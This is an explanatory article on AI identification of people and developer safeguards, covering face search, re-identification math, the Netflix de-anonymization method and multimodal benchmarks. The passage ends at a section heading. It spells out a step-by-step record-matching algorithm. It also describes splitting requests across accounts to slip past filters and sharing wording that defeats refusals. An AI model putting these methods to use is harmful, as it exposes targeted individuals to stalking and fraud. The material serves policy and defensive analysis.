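# Limiting AI's ability to identify individuals as a safeguard against targeted misuse

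## Identifying people with AI, and the ways to withhold it

AI models that process text and images can often work out who someone is, sometimes from only a face, a writing style, or a few scattered facts such as a job, a town and an unusual hobby. This ability has many ordinary uses, but it can also help someone stalk, expose, defraud or persecute a chosen individual, which is called *targeted misuse*. Some developers therefore make their models decline to identify people, or try to keep the models from gaining the ability. *Withholding* means any deliberate step a developer takes to keep users from getting identifications from a model.

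Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a stranger at a tram stop and asks, "who is this?" Replying with her name would be *identification*, which means naming the particular person a face, text or record belongs to. If the user instead uploads a second photograph and asks whether both show the same woman, the task is *verification*, which checks whether two samples come from the same person without searching for a name. *Attribute inference* means guessing facts about a person without naming them, such as that the woman is about thirty, probably a nurse given her lanyard, and probably in Lisbon given the tram. *Re-identification*, which researchers often call deanonymization, means attaching a real identity to data someone already holds without knowing whose it is, such as a forum account under a made-up name or a medical file with no name.

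These four overlap. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes re-identification as building a profile of an anonymous person from their posts, then matching the profile to a known identity. The first step is repeated attribute inference. A model that gives no names but guesses age, employer and city has done that step, and a user with a search engine may manage the second. Verification can also become identification. Someone who checks the tram-stop photograph against the staff portraits of every hospital in Lisbon, one pair at a time, may end up with a name. According to Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition*, the public version of OpenAI's GPT-4 refused both kinds of request in 2023.

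### Three cases on the border

When a news photograph's caption names the woman pictured, a model that repeats her name is only reading text that the user could also read. Anthropic made a similar distinction between reading a name and recognizing a face in 2024. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, quoted the company's standing instructions for its chat model Claude, which told it to respond as if "completely face blind". If the user supplied a name, Claude could discuss the named person but could not confirm that this was the person in the picture. The rule keeps Claude from using faces to identify people, but it helps less when text in the picture is a partial clue. For example, a runner's race number can be matched to a name in the published results without using the runner's face.

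In the second case, a user labels one holiday picture with their sister's name and asks which of the others show her. The system compares faces with a *gallery*, a set of known people, but the user assembled it and already knows everyone in it. Google Photos offers this within a single user's library. The Understanding AI article favors keeping such features and outlawing the identification of total strangers. A commenter on the article proposed a technical version of this rule, which would allow recognition when the user supplies the gallery and forbid it when the app does, with an exception for police who have a warrant. That seems a good starting point, but the software cannot tell a sister from a neighbor whose pictures the user has been collecting for months.

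The third case is a senator speaking at a rally. Naming the senator is identification by any definition, but it seems to harm no one. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a model should provide information about public figures that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. For example, it should give out an official's office phone number but not the personal one. (OpenAI has since reorganized the document, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained in October 2026.) The rule concerns information rather than faces, but the same reasoning would let a model name the senator without revealing where the senator lives.

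Anthropic's restriction is broader. According to *Vision*, its guide for software developers, Claude refuses to name people in images, and the guide mentions no exception for famous people. Users therefore can't get the name of a senator photographed at a podium, but the model never has to distinguish public figures from private individuals. This matters because the same photograph may also show a volunteer standing behind the podium.

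### Memory and search

A system can put a name to a face in two ways. In *recognition from memory*, the model uses only what training left in its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Whether it can name someone this way depends largely on how famous they are. In 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, GPT-4 could recognize OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because its training had included many pictures of him, but it could not recognize people who appear in few pictures online. The woman at the tram stop probably could not be identified this way.

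A person who is not famous is much less safe from *recognition by search*, in which a system compares a sample with a database or with pages found on the web. The company Clearview AI built a search engine for faces that takes a photograph and returns others of the same person, with details of where each came from. By 2023 the company claimed to have a database of 30 billion images. One early source was the payment service Venmo, whose public feed showed users' names next to their pictures. Kashmir Hill, a reporter who wrote a book about Clearview, told Understanding AI that the recognition algorithm is now fairly easy to get and that the database was what set the company apart. One picture with a name beside it can be enough for this kind of search to identify someone.

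The two routes call for different safeguards. When a model's weights link a face to a name, the developer has to change what the model learns or train it not to answer. A model that has learned no faces can still name a person if it has access to an outside database that makes the link. Cutting off that access doesn't stop a model from naming celebrities whose faces it learned in training.

AI can identify people from text in the same way, and identification by search is harder to prevent there. Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent (a model that can take actions, in this case web searches) a description of a person based on their posts. The agent looked for candidates online and compared them with the description. This mostly takes general skill at reading, searching and weighing evidence, which a developer can hardly remove without making the model bad at ordinary research.

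### Where an attacker needs the name

Targeted misuse tends to have four steps: the attacker chooses a target, identifies them, locates them, and then approaches or attacks them. An article in Understanding AI gives the hypothetical example of a woman who declines to give a stranger in a bar her phone number. Without face recognition, the matter ends when she leaves, but with it the man can photograph her, learn her name, and turn up at her home or workplace the next day. Her name was the only thing he lacked. Someone furious at an anonymous blogger also lacks only a name, and has the blogger's writing to work from instead of a photograph. In both cases, withholding identification prevents the later steps, provided the attacker cannot get it elsewhere.

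Many attackers already know who their target is. A former partner knows the victim's name and face, and often the workplace and the names of friends, so a refusal to answer "who is this?" does not hinder them. The ability to identify people can still help such an attacker. One threat that Lermen and colleagues describe is a stalker who knows who the victim is and wants to find the victim's pseudonymous account, which is re-identification in reverse, from name to account. Face search can also help someone who has the name, because the pages where the pictures appear may reveal a new town or gym.

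A fraudster may already have a list of names and need details that make a message convincing, such as each person's employer or manager. The useful safeguard here is a limit on gathering personal information. The OpenAI document says the model must decline requests for private or sensitive information about people, even when it is available online. In one example, a user seeking a business partnership asks for the home addresses and Social Security numbers of everyone at a company. The model should decline that part of the request and suggest another way to start the partnership.

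If identification is cheap, an attacker can also identify people first and choose targets afterwards, by running it on thousands of accounts and picking from the resulting names. A government that wants to know who its online critics are would work this way. Lermen and colleagues argue that this ability to identify people in bulk is the real change. A skilled investigator would notice the same clues that their system uses, but an investigator's hours cost too much to spend on everybody. On this view, withholding the capability can do some good even when it is imperfect, as long as identifying each person stays expensive.

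### Where a developer can withhold

A developer can step in at several points, from the choice of training data to the choice of customers.

| Point | How it works | Route affected |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer leaves out or masks material that ties names to faces or personal details, so that the model never learns the link. | Memory |
| Unlearning | The developer changes a trained model so that it no longer holds particular knowledge. | Memory |
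| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline requests for identification, though the underlying ability may remain. | Both |
| Input and output filters | Separate software checks the user's prompt or image, or the model's answer, and blocks or alters it. | Both |
| Tools not connected | The developer gives the model no face search, people database or web access. | Search |
| Account monitoring | The developer looks for suspicious patterns in a user's requests and can suspend the account. | Both, often after the fact |
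| Approved access | The developer vets users and gives the ability only to those it accepts. | Both |

Developers combine these methods. OpenAI (2025) describes a series of steps that starts before training. The company excludes sites that mainly compile personal data, removes duplicate content so that the model is less likely to learn about private individuals, and runs a tool called Privacy Filter that masks details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. The tool is meant to distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details, so information about famous people is deliberately kept. OpenAI then trains the model to refuse requests for private information, even when that information is publicly available.

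Filters can limit a response without blocking the request. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* describes automated systems that, in 2024, flagged prompts that broke the company's rules and triggered an instruction to the model to respond more cautiously. Another kind of filter alters the image. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat blurred faces before analyzing a picture, but The Decoder found that it still recommended ways to find the person through Google Images or social media.

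Account monitoring can catch some of the misuse that the other measures miss. OpenAI accepts that users will sometimes misuse information that a model was right to give, and it handles these cases through its usage policies, which let it act against the account. Clearview is an example of approved access, since by 2023 only law enforcement could use it. The company agreed to the main restriction in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union.

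The last four measures in the table work only if the developer runs the model on its own servers. Anyone can download, run and retrain the parameters of an *open-weight model*. Its users can leave out the filters and connect any search tools they like, and nobody monitors their accounts. Only the effects of the first three measures remain in the downloaded parameters, and further training may undo those too. When a withheld ability returns this way, it is called *recovery*.

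### Counting right and wrong names

Two numbers measure how well a system identifies people. *Precision* is the share of the names the system gives that are correct. *Recall* is the share of identifiable people whom the system names correctly.

In one test, Lermen and colleagues selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the details that directly identified them. Their agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86 (these counts total 337, not 338). Of the 251 names it offered, 90% were correct (precision). It correctly named 67% of the 338 users (recall).

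A system can usually raise its precision and lower its recall by not naming anyone when it is unsure. Recall matters more to a person in hiding, because it is close to the chance that a search finds them. Low precision puts other people at risk, because a wrong name leads the attacker to the wrong person.

Precision also depends on how many of the people searched for can be found at all, and everyone in this test could be. Suppose the agent also searched for 3,380 people with no findable identity, and gave a wrong name for the same share of them as in the test, 25 in 338. That would add 250 wrong names and lower precision from 90% to 45%, even though the agent was no less capable. The recall figure probably overstates the agent's ability too, because, as the researchers point out, people who link to their LinkedIn pages may never have cared much about anonymity.

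### What each kind of evidence can answer

Experiments like this one, in which the researchers know the right answers, can measure how well a system identifies people from photographs, writing style or scattered facts, but not how many people would use it to do harm. Theoretical work addresses the more basic question of how few facts are enough to single out one person, whatever system does the matching.

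Tests on released models measure how often a model refuses and how often it names someone anyway. Developers run some of these tests themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did worse than its predecessor, Opus 5, in multi-turn test conversations about tracking and surveillance. The result covers only replies to testers, so it doesn't show whether the model helped any real stalkers. Experiments on unlearning and retraining can show whether an ability has been removed or only suppressed.

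Case reports show what misusers did and whether they needed an AI model, but they seldom cover attempts that a refusal stopped. The people disadvantaged when AI won't identify someone can best describe what they lose. Blind users who tried an early image-description app based on GPT-4 told OpenAI that they wanted to know the faces of the people they meet, which, as Understanding AI reported, a sighted person can learn just by looking.

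## Theory: how few facts single out a person

A single fact rarely identifies a person, but a few facts together often do. Information theory measures each fact's contribution in *bits*. One bit halves the number of people a description could fit, so learning that an unknown person is female gives about one bit. A fact that is true of a share p of people gives −log₂(p) bits, so rarer facts give more. For example, a fact true of one person in eight gives three bits.

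The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, calculated how much different facts narrow down who someone is, in bits, using the 2007 world population of about 6.6 billion. A birthday without the year gives 8.5 bits, because about one person in 365 shares it. Living in US ZIP code 90210, in Beverly Hills, gives 18.2 bits, since 21,733 people lived there, and living in 40203, in Louisville, Kentucky, gives 23.8, since only 452 did. Singling out one person on Earth takes about 33 bits, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, more than the world population. Singling out one US resident takes about 28.2 bits, according to *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025). A birthday, a sex and the Louisville ZIP code together give 33.3 bits, which is probably enough to identify one person.

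Bits from different facts can be added together only if the facts are independent. Someone who knows your birthday learns nothing new from your star sign. The totals can also mislead because they are averages, and the 33-bit rule assumes that every combination of facts is equally common. Rocher and colleagues calculate that facts carrying 40 bits on average could correctly identify 99% of the world's population or only 45%, depending on how unevenly people are spread across the combinations. Bits are good for a rough estimate, but to find out how many people a set of facts singles out, researchers have to count them.

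### Three facts about an American

The best-known estimate comes from Sweeney (2000), *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*. Using the 1990 census, Sweeney estimated that the combination of ZIP code, sex and full date of birth was probably unique for 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87%. The share was 53% with the town instead of the ZIP code, and 18% with the county. According to John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, the ZIP code gives 13.8 bits of information on average, and all three facts together give 29.7. That is slightly more than is needed to single out one American, which makes the 87% plausible.

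The census tables did not list birth dates, so Sweeney inferred uniqueness from how crowded each ZIP code was. The method splits residents into age bands and counts the possible combinations of birth date and sex in each band. For ages 19 to 24 there are 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380. If a ZIP code had no more residents of that age than combinations, Sweeney counted all of them as likely to be unique, and otherwise none of them. This is too generous just below the limit. If 4,380 people fall at random into 4,380 combinations, only about 37% have one to themselves. (It is too strict just above the limit, where some people are still unique.)

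Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, redid the count and got 63% for the 2000 census and 61% for 1990. Golle used the number of men and women of each age in each ZIP code and assumed that births are spread evenly across the year. In a group of n people with the same sex, birth year and ZIP code, the expected share who have a birthday no one else in the group has is (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. The median American under 50 belongs to a group of about 200, which gives 58%. Golle could not definitively explain the gap between the two studies, but suspected that coarse ZIP-level data from 1990 was partly responsible. Sweeney's counting rule probably contributed too. 63% seems the better figure to use, though 87% still circulates.

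People are much harder to single out without their exact day of birth. Golle found that 4.2% of Americans were unique by sex, ZIP code, and month and year of birth, and 0.2% were unique when only the year of birth was used. But people who are not unique may still share their details with only a few others. If an attacker knows someone's sex, full birth date and county instead of ZIP code, 14.8% of people are unique, and 43.6% are in a group of five or fewer.

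A unique record lets someone recognize the same person again, but naming that person takes another source that links the facts to a name. *33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that politicians and privacy advocates had blurred the difference between being unique and being named. Sweeney's source was the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which cost twenty dollars and gave names alongside the same three facts that appeared in hospital data without names.

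*Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier on Security, 2013) describes a later test of how often this works. About 579 volunteers in a DNA research project had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney's team used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of them, or 42%, and the project confirmed 97% of the names, allowing for nicknames. The share named was well below even Golle's 63%, so ITIF's distinction matters in practice. But it is less reassuring now than in 2011, because an AI agent with web access can search for the second source itself.

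### Matching a few films to one record

Linking records on three exact facts fails if one of them is wrong. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, built a method that tolerates mistakes and works with whatever facts the attacker knows. They tested it on about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, which Netflix had published without names in 2006 so that outsiders could help improve its recommendations.

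Suppose an attacker has chatted with a colleague about films, and knows roughly what she thought of a few and when she watched them. The method then has four steps:

1. For every record in the dataset, compare the rating and date of each film the attacker knows about with what the attacker believes. Closer agreement earns a higher score.
2. Multiply each film's score by 1/log(number of subscribers who rated it), and add up the results. A film with 100 ratings counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000, because far fewer people could have watched it.
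3. Subtract the second-highest total from the highest, and divide by the standard deviation of all the totals.
4. If the result is below 1.5, report no match. Otherwise, report the record with the highest total.

The required gap matters because some record always scores highest, even if the colleague isn't in the data, and Netflix had published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this case by deleting a target's record and running the search again. With high probability, the method correctly reported no match.

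To measure how much an attacker would need to know, Narayanan and Shmatikov drew facts from the Netflix records themselves and added errors. Eight ratings, of which two could be completely wrong, singled out 99% of records when the dates were up to 14 days off. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days singled out 68%. For the remaining 32%, the attacker needed only about 3 more bits of information, compared with 19 at the start, which is like choosing among eight equally likely records instead of 480,189.

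In a much smaller trial with real outside information, Narayanan and Shmatikov took a few dozen people who had posted ratings on the public film site IMDb and looked for their private Netflix records. They found two matches, with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations, while nearly everyone else had a gap of 2 or less. Nobody could confirm the matches, but gaps that large are very unlikely to be coincidences. One of the Netflix records suggested the person's political and religious views, which their IMDb ratings had not revealed.

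A few facts are enough because most subscribers have nobody similar to them in the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov also proved a bound on the number of facts needed, based on how quickly additional facts rule out wrong records. If a wrong record agrees with each known fact at most one time in ten, for example, it agrees with all of m randomly chosen facts at most one time in 10ᵐ. With eight facts and 480,189 records, the expected number of wrong records that fit everything is at most about 0.005. A dataset ten times as large would require just one more fact, so being in a larger dataset gives a person little extra protection.

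### Four places and times

People's movements are at least as distinctive as their tastes. According to Lermen and colleagues, de Montjoye and colleagues showed in 2013 that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in mobile phone data. The share depends on the dataset. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four such points singled out nearly 75% of people in phone records from Shenzhen, China, and that more points raised this only to about 80%.

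People can still be singled out in a location dataset that covers a whole country. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* gives a lower bound of 22% for this risk, using locations accurate to about a square kilometer and an hour. The United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts a risk of at most 5%.

These results are most worrying for people whose attacker already knows them. A former partner can easily list four places where the victim was last month and, with access to the data, could use them to find the rest of the victim's movements. An attacker who starts from an unnamed trace still needs something that links it to a name, such as the address where the phone is at night.

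### Why rare targets are hard to find

Searches for people who appear nowhere the system can look lower its precision, as in the Hacker News example. Lermen and colleagues derive a formula for the size of this effect. Suppose an attacker runs M searches for people the system could find and N for people it could not. The share of findable people is π = M/(M + N). The system's behavior comes down to three rates:

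- TPR, the true positive rate, is recall, the share of findable people it names correctly.
- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of findable people to whom it gives a wrong name.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of unfindable people to whom it gives any name at all.

The system therefore gives M × TPR correct names and M × FMR + N × FPIR wrong ones. Dividing the correct names by all the names, and then both parts of the fraction by M + N, gives:

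Precision = πTPR / (πTPR + πFMR + (1 − π)FPIR)

When π is tiny, nearly every search is for someone unfindable, so even a very small FPIR can produce far more wrong names than correct ones. Suppose π is 1 in 10,000. In ten million searches, 1,000 people are findable, and a system with 9% recall names 90 of them correctly. To reach 90% precision, it can give at most 10 wrong names. Even if all 10 come from searches for the 9,999,000 unfindable people, the FPIR can be no higher than about one in a million.

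Lermen and colleagues report at least 9% recall at 90% precision when linking Reddit users' older comments to their newer ones. But their test included only 5,000 users with no match to find. A false match for just one of them would be an error rate of 200 per million, too high for 90% precision, so the reported figure must come from a setting that produced no false matches among the 5,000. Zero errors in 5,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 600 per million (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, precision would be 1.5% rather than 90%. The researchers present their broader claim, that such attacks work even when almost nobody has a match, as a conjecture, and it should remain one until someone runs a much larger test.

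Face search has the same problem, and the number of comparisons makes it worse. Suppose the gallery contains ten million people, and a comparison between two different people wrongly counts as a match one time in a million. Searching for someone who isn't in the gallery will then produce ten false matches on average. To keep the chance of any false match at 1%, the error rate per comparison has to be about one in a billion.

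Even then, the results depend on who the user searches for. Suppose the system finds 90% of the people who are in the gallery and never confuses them with anyone else. With an FPIR of 1%, precision is 99% if half the people searched for are in the gallery, but only 8% if one in a thousand is. The same software could therefore be reliable with a gallery that covers most people the user meets, and mostly wrong with an equally large one that covers few of them. (This treats comparisons as independent, which is optimistic for anyone with a twin.)

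Larger galleries also make it harder to pick the right person when that person is present. Rocher and colleagues model this case, in which π is 1, and forecast from published test results that one face recognition system would still pick the right person out of all 7.53 billion people 62% of the time. A method based on writing style would lose accuracy quickly once there were more than 100 to 1,000 candidates. The face forecast is very rough, since it extrapolates from a gallery of one million. When the researchers checked forecasts for comparable methods against galleries a thousand times larger than the sample, the forecasts were typically off by about 23 percentage points.

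Low precision protects an individual target less than it might seem to. A stalker who knows roughly what the victim's life looks like can go through ten candidates and recognize the right one. Low precision is a bigger obstacle for someone identifying people in bulk, who can't check every name.

### Can a capable model lack the ability?

Narayanan and Shmatikov needed tidy tables and an algorithm designed for the job. A capable language model can work from ordinary writing, which leads to an argument that developers cannot remove identification at all:

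1. Identifying someone from text consists of reading the text for facts, searching for people who fit them, and comparing the candidates.
2. Ordinary users need all of these skills. A recruiter looks for people with a particular background, and a historian works out which of three men named John Carter signed a letter.
3. A model with these skills can use them one after another, or a user can request each step separately and join up the results.
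4. A developer therefore cannot remove the ability to identify people without also removing skills that make the model useful.

Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about safeguards because each task their system performs (summarizing, searching and ranking) looks harmless by itself.

This argument seems right about ability, but it is weaker as an argument that nobody can detect the misuse. Lermen and colleagues state their purpose quite openly in their published prompts. In one, they ask for traits that would help pick out a specific person among thousands, and in another, they ask which of two pairs of accounts is more likely to be a true match. A filter could catch requests like these, but an attacker who knew about it could ask for "a summary of this user's interests" instead and send the next step from another account. The developer would then have to notice a pattern across requests,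 since no single request would reveal the plan.

The argument also assumes that the model has something to search. If it has no web access or database, a user can still search by hand and paste in the candidates.

The argument does not hold for faces. A model cannot work out a stranger's name from her face, however well it describes the face or however long it reasons, because nothing about a face implies a name. The name has to come from a link learned in training or from a gallery of named faces. A developer can in principle withhold both and still have a model that reads, reasons and describes pictures well. Removing the ability to identify people is therefore most likely to work for faces.

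There are two ways around this. A photograph usually shows more than a face, so a model can still work from scattered facts, such as the name of a hospital on a lanyard. A model that can verify whether two pictures show the same person can also identify someone by comparing their photograph with captioned pictures on the web. To prevent that, a developer would have to block face comparison as well. Face comparison is a much narrower skill than general reasoning, but it still has ordinary uses, such as following one character through a film.

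### What extra effort buys

Lermen and colleagues use the term *practical obscurity* for the protection people had while re-identification was expensive. Their web-searching agent largely removed that protection, at $1 to $4 per profile. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), AI agents repeated the Netflix attack without a specially designed algorithm.

A safeguard can deter some attackers by restoring part of the difficulty of identifying someone. Suppose a name is worth v to an attacker, the chance of getting it is p, and the money, time and risk of trying amount to c. The attacker goes ahead if pv is greater than c. A safeguard that adds effort worth e stops the attackers for whom pv is between c and c + e. Those with a higher pv carry on, and those with a lower pv would not have tried anyway. If most attackers fall between c and c + e, a safeguard that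 many people know how to defeat could still prevent most of the harm.

The effect of withholding depends heavily on the number of targets. At $4 each, naming 10,000 anonymous critics costs $40,000. If withholding forced the attacker to use human investigators who took three hours per person at $50 an hour (hypothetical figures), the bill would be $1.5 million. Some governments would pay that, but an online harassment group would not. For a single target, the cost would rise from $4 to $150, or three hours of the attacker's own time. That won't stop an obsessed stalker, but it might stop someone whose anger would pass within days.

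One weakness of this argument is that the effort may be needed only once. If one person finds wording that gets past a model's refusals and posts it, others can copy it with almost no effort. The same is true if someone retrains an open-weight model and shares the result. A safeguard also can't add more effort than it takes to switch to another tool that does the job equally well, so a developer's refusal does little if a competent rival answers the same question for free.

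Theory can't determine v, p and e for real attackers, or how many people give up after one refusal, how many reword the request, and how many never consider using an AI model because they already have a face-search subscription or a friend in common with the target.

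## Experiments on photographs: faces and places

A model that works with pictures and text can learn to name people even though nobody designed it to. Developers train such models on captioned pictures from the web, and many captions contain names. When the same name repeatedly appears with the same face, the model learns to associate them, just as it learns what a giraffe looks like.

OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, shows the process in its simplest form because it only matches pictures with texts. One part of CLIP turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and another turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training moves each picture's vector closer to its own caption's vector and further from those of other captions. To classify a picture, a user supplies some possible descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a horse", and CLIP picks the one whose vector is closest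 to the picture's. If the user supplies people's names instead, CLIP picks a name. Many chat models that accept pictures join an image encoder, often one of this kind, to a language model, so they can learn names from captions too.

### How many captioned pictures it takes

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, tested how often someone has to appear in the training data before CLIP can identify them. For each person, they gave CLIP up to 30 photographs and a list of 1,000 names that included the right one. CLIP chose a name for each photograph, and they took the most common choice. They did this with 21 caption wordings and counted the person as identified if the right name was the most common choice for at least one wording. A model choosing names at random would almost never pass this test.

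Some of the models were trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures. The researchers looked up 507 well-known actors and found all of them in it. They had to search among European actors to find eight who were absent. They tested three models on 144 people whose names appeared fewer than 300 times, and each model recognized more than 69% of them. None recognized any of the eight absent actors, but eight people are too few to show that false recognitions are rare.

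A second experiment was better controlled. The researchers added named pictures of 100 actors to a collection of 2.8 million pictures, left out another 100 actors, and trained new models on the result. With 75 pictures of each added actor, the models recognized over 95% of the added actors and under 2% of those left out. With ten pictures of each, they recognized about two thirds of the added actors, and with one picture of each, 24.9%.

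Being a tiny part of a huge dataset seems to give little protection. In LAION-400M, 25 to 50 pictures were enough for the largest model to recognize about three people in five, which is close to the ten-picture result in the small collection. But 50 pictures in 400 million is one in 8 million, while ten in 2.8 million is one in 280,000. The number of captioned pictures therefore appears to matter much more than their share of the data. (The comparison is rough, because the models also differed in size and training.)

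Someone who isn't famous, such as a town councillor or a keen amateur runner, can have ten captioned pictures online. Still, the test was easier than naming a stranger, because the right name was always on the list and the model usually had many photographs to work from. To protect privacy, the researchers included only public figures. Captions are probably less informative for private people, who may appear in a group photo above a row of four names or share their name with thousands of others.

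Developers can weaken the link by removing names from captions, as the makers of the smaller collection did when they replaced actors' names with words like "actor". The experiment doesn't show how well that works by itself, because the researchers had also searched the collection for unnamed pictures of their actors, to keep those from affecting the results.

### How a dedicated face search works

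Developers train a dedicated face recognition system on many pictures of many people, until it maps pictures of the same person to vectors that are close together and pictures of different people to vectors that are far apart. The system doesn't need to learn anyone's name, and it also works for people who were not in the training data.

According to slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), face search software detects the face, extracts its features, and compares them with a gallery to produce a list of candidates. Only candidates above a chosen similarity threshold count as matches. Adding a person to the gallery takes one picture and no retraining.

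NIST runs the best-known public tests of this software. It ranks systems by how often they miss people who are in the gallery, with each system's threshold set so that three in a thousand searches for people outside the gallery produce a false match (Biometric Update, *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*). In 2025 the Japanese company NEC had the best result on a gallery of 12 million police mugshots, with an error rate of 0.07% (Biometric Update, *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*). In March 2026 it announced a rate of 0.06% in the latest round (NEC, 2026).

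In the newest result, from August 2026, the French competitor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first on the 12 million mugshots. It also said it had cut its errors on visa and border pictures by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The company gave no absolute error rates, but if NEC's 2025 entry was still in the ranking, IDEMIA's rate on the mugshots should be no higher than 0.07%.

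Even at these error rates, precision would be only 25% if one in a thousand of the people searched for were in the gallery.

Accuracy also depends on the quality of the pictures. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warned that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots, taken with the subject's cooperation and an attendant present. A snapshot of the woman at the tram stop would have neither. In slides for a NIST conference, ROC (2024), a face recognition software company, put accuracy at about 95% for several systems that matched frontal pictures with profile views in a database of 1.6 million. Those were still mugshots, and the company listed photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions as a remaining challenge. The error rate for a snapshot of a stranger is therefore probably well above 0.07%, though these results don't show how far above.

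### General models are worse at comparing faces

General multimodal models, which handle pictures as well as text, do much worse than dedicated software at deciding whether two pictures show the same person. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested 27 open-weight models on this task. Half the pairs showed the same person, so guessing would score 50%. Twelve of the models averaged under 53%. The table compares the best of the 27, Qwen2-VL-7B from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a dedicated face recognition model.

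| Pairs of photographs | Qwen2-VL-7B | Dedicated model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures from the web | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| Same people in different poses | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| Same people at different ages | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| Pictures about 30 years apart | 66.0% | 98.3% |
| Average of six datasets | 81.1% | 97.3% |

An accuracy of 81% would be nearly useless for searching a gallery. If the error rate were 19% for both matching and non-matching pairs, comparing a stranger with 1,000 portraits of other people would give about 190 false matches. Dedicated systems can work with one false match per million comparisons. At that setting, even a system ranked 112th in a NIST test missed only 1.08% of the true matches between border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

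General models match faces more accurately when they have many pictures of each person. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports equal error rates, measured at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. The best model had a rate of 5.1% on a dataset with an average of 20 images in each set compared. On another dataset, with fewer than four images per set, several models had rates of around 35%. The study attributes the difference to the number of images. Someone who has saved a victim's whole photo feed is closer to the first case.

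FaceLLM-8B, the model with the 5.1% rate, had received further training on faces. The best model without such training had a rate of 8.5%. This suggests that users can improve an open-weight model's face matching, but the improved model still matches faces much less accurately than dedicated software.

General models may rely partly on the surroundings when they compare photographs of faces. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) found that they did best when the picture included some of the surroundings, although too much background made some of them less accurate. Surroundings could help match two pictures from the same party, but they are less useful for recognizing someone years later in another city. The accuracy of general models also varies by race. In the test by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 77% on pairs of white people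 and 60% on pairs of Black people, while the dedicated model scored 98% or more on both.

All the general models scored here are open-weight. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel left out commercial models because of restrictions in the datasets' licenses. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the gap may have narrowed. But an attacker who has a gallery has little reason to use a chatbot when dedicated software compares faces better. Restricting face comparison in a general model matters more when the user has no such software, or wants the model to combine a face with other clues.

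### Linking scattered pictures of one person

A model that can work out which images belong to the same person, such as a selfie, a prescription label, a boarding pass and a picture of a front door, can build a profile of that person. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability using 40 invented people, so that no real person was exposed. Each had ten images and a written description, with clues such as a face, fingerprints, a name, an address and travel details.

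Five of the nine tasks were about linking clues. In these, a model had to:

- decide whether different images belonged to the same person
- infer one private fact from another
- follow a chain of clues, such as from a face to a place to a name
- assign known facts to the right person
- connect a picture with a text about the same person

The other four tasks tested whether a model could notice private information, read it and mark where it was in the picture.

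On the linking tasks, the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking had the highest overall score, 0.87 out of 1. A version with an eighth of the parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, also scored 0.87 to two decimal places. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.83, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored only 0.46.

GPT-5's low score mostly reflects refusals, which counted as failures. It refused 45% of the tasks and got 91% of the others right. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 0.56 overall and 0.92 on the tasks it answered. Sun and colleagues conclude that refusals can hide a strong ability to link clues. That seems right, but the 91% may overestimate this ability, because the tasks GPT-5 refused could have been harder than the ones it answered.

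The refusals were also inconsistent. GPT-5 refused 43% of the tasks in English and 56% in Chinese. When the researchers set it to reason for longer, its overall refusal rate rose from 50% at the medium setting to 68%, and its score fell from 0.46 to 0.10. They attribute the fall to greater caution about privacy. But refusals rose by only 18 percentage points while the score fell by 36, so GPT-5 must also have failed many tasks that it didn't refuse, which greater caution doesn't explain.

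The small open-weight models may matter more to an attacker than GPT-5. Qwen3-VL-8B refused only 0.5% of the time and had an overall score of 0.87, so a user whom another model refuses can get similar help from a model on their own computer.

The test made linking easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers gave each invented person clues that fitted together and a model only had to connect them. In a real collection of pictures from the web, most of the people are irrelevant, clues are missing, and coincidences can mislead. However, the models could not search an outside database, and an agent with web access might succeed where the supplied pictures were not enough.

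### Working out where a picture was taken

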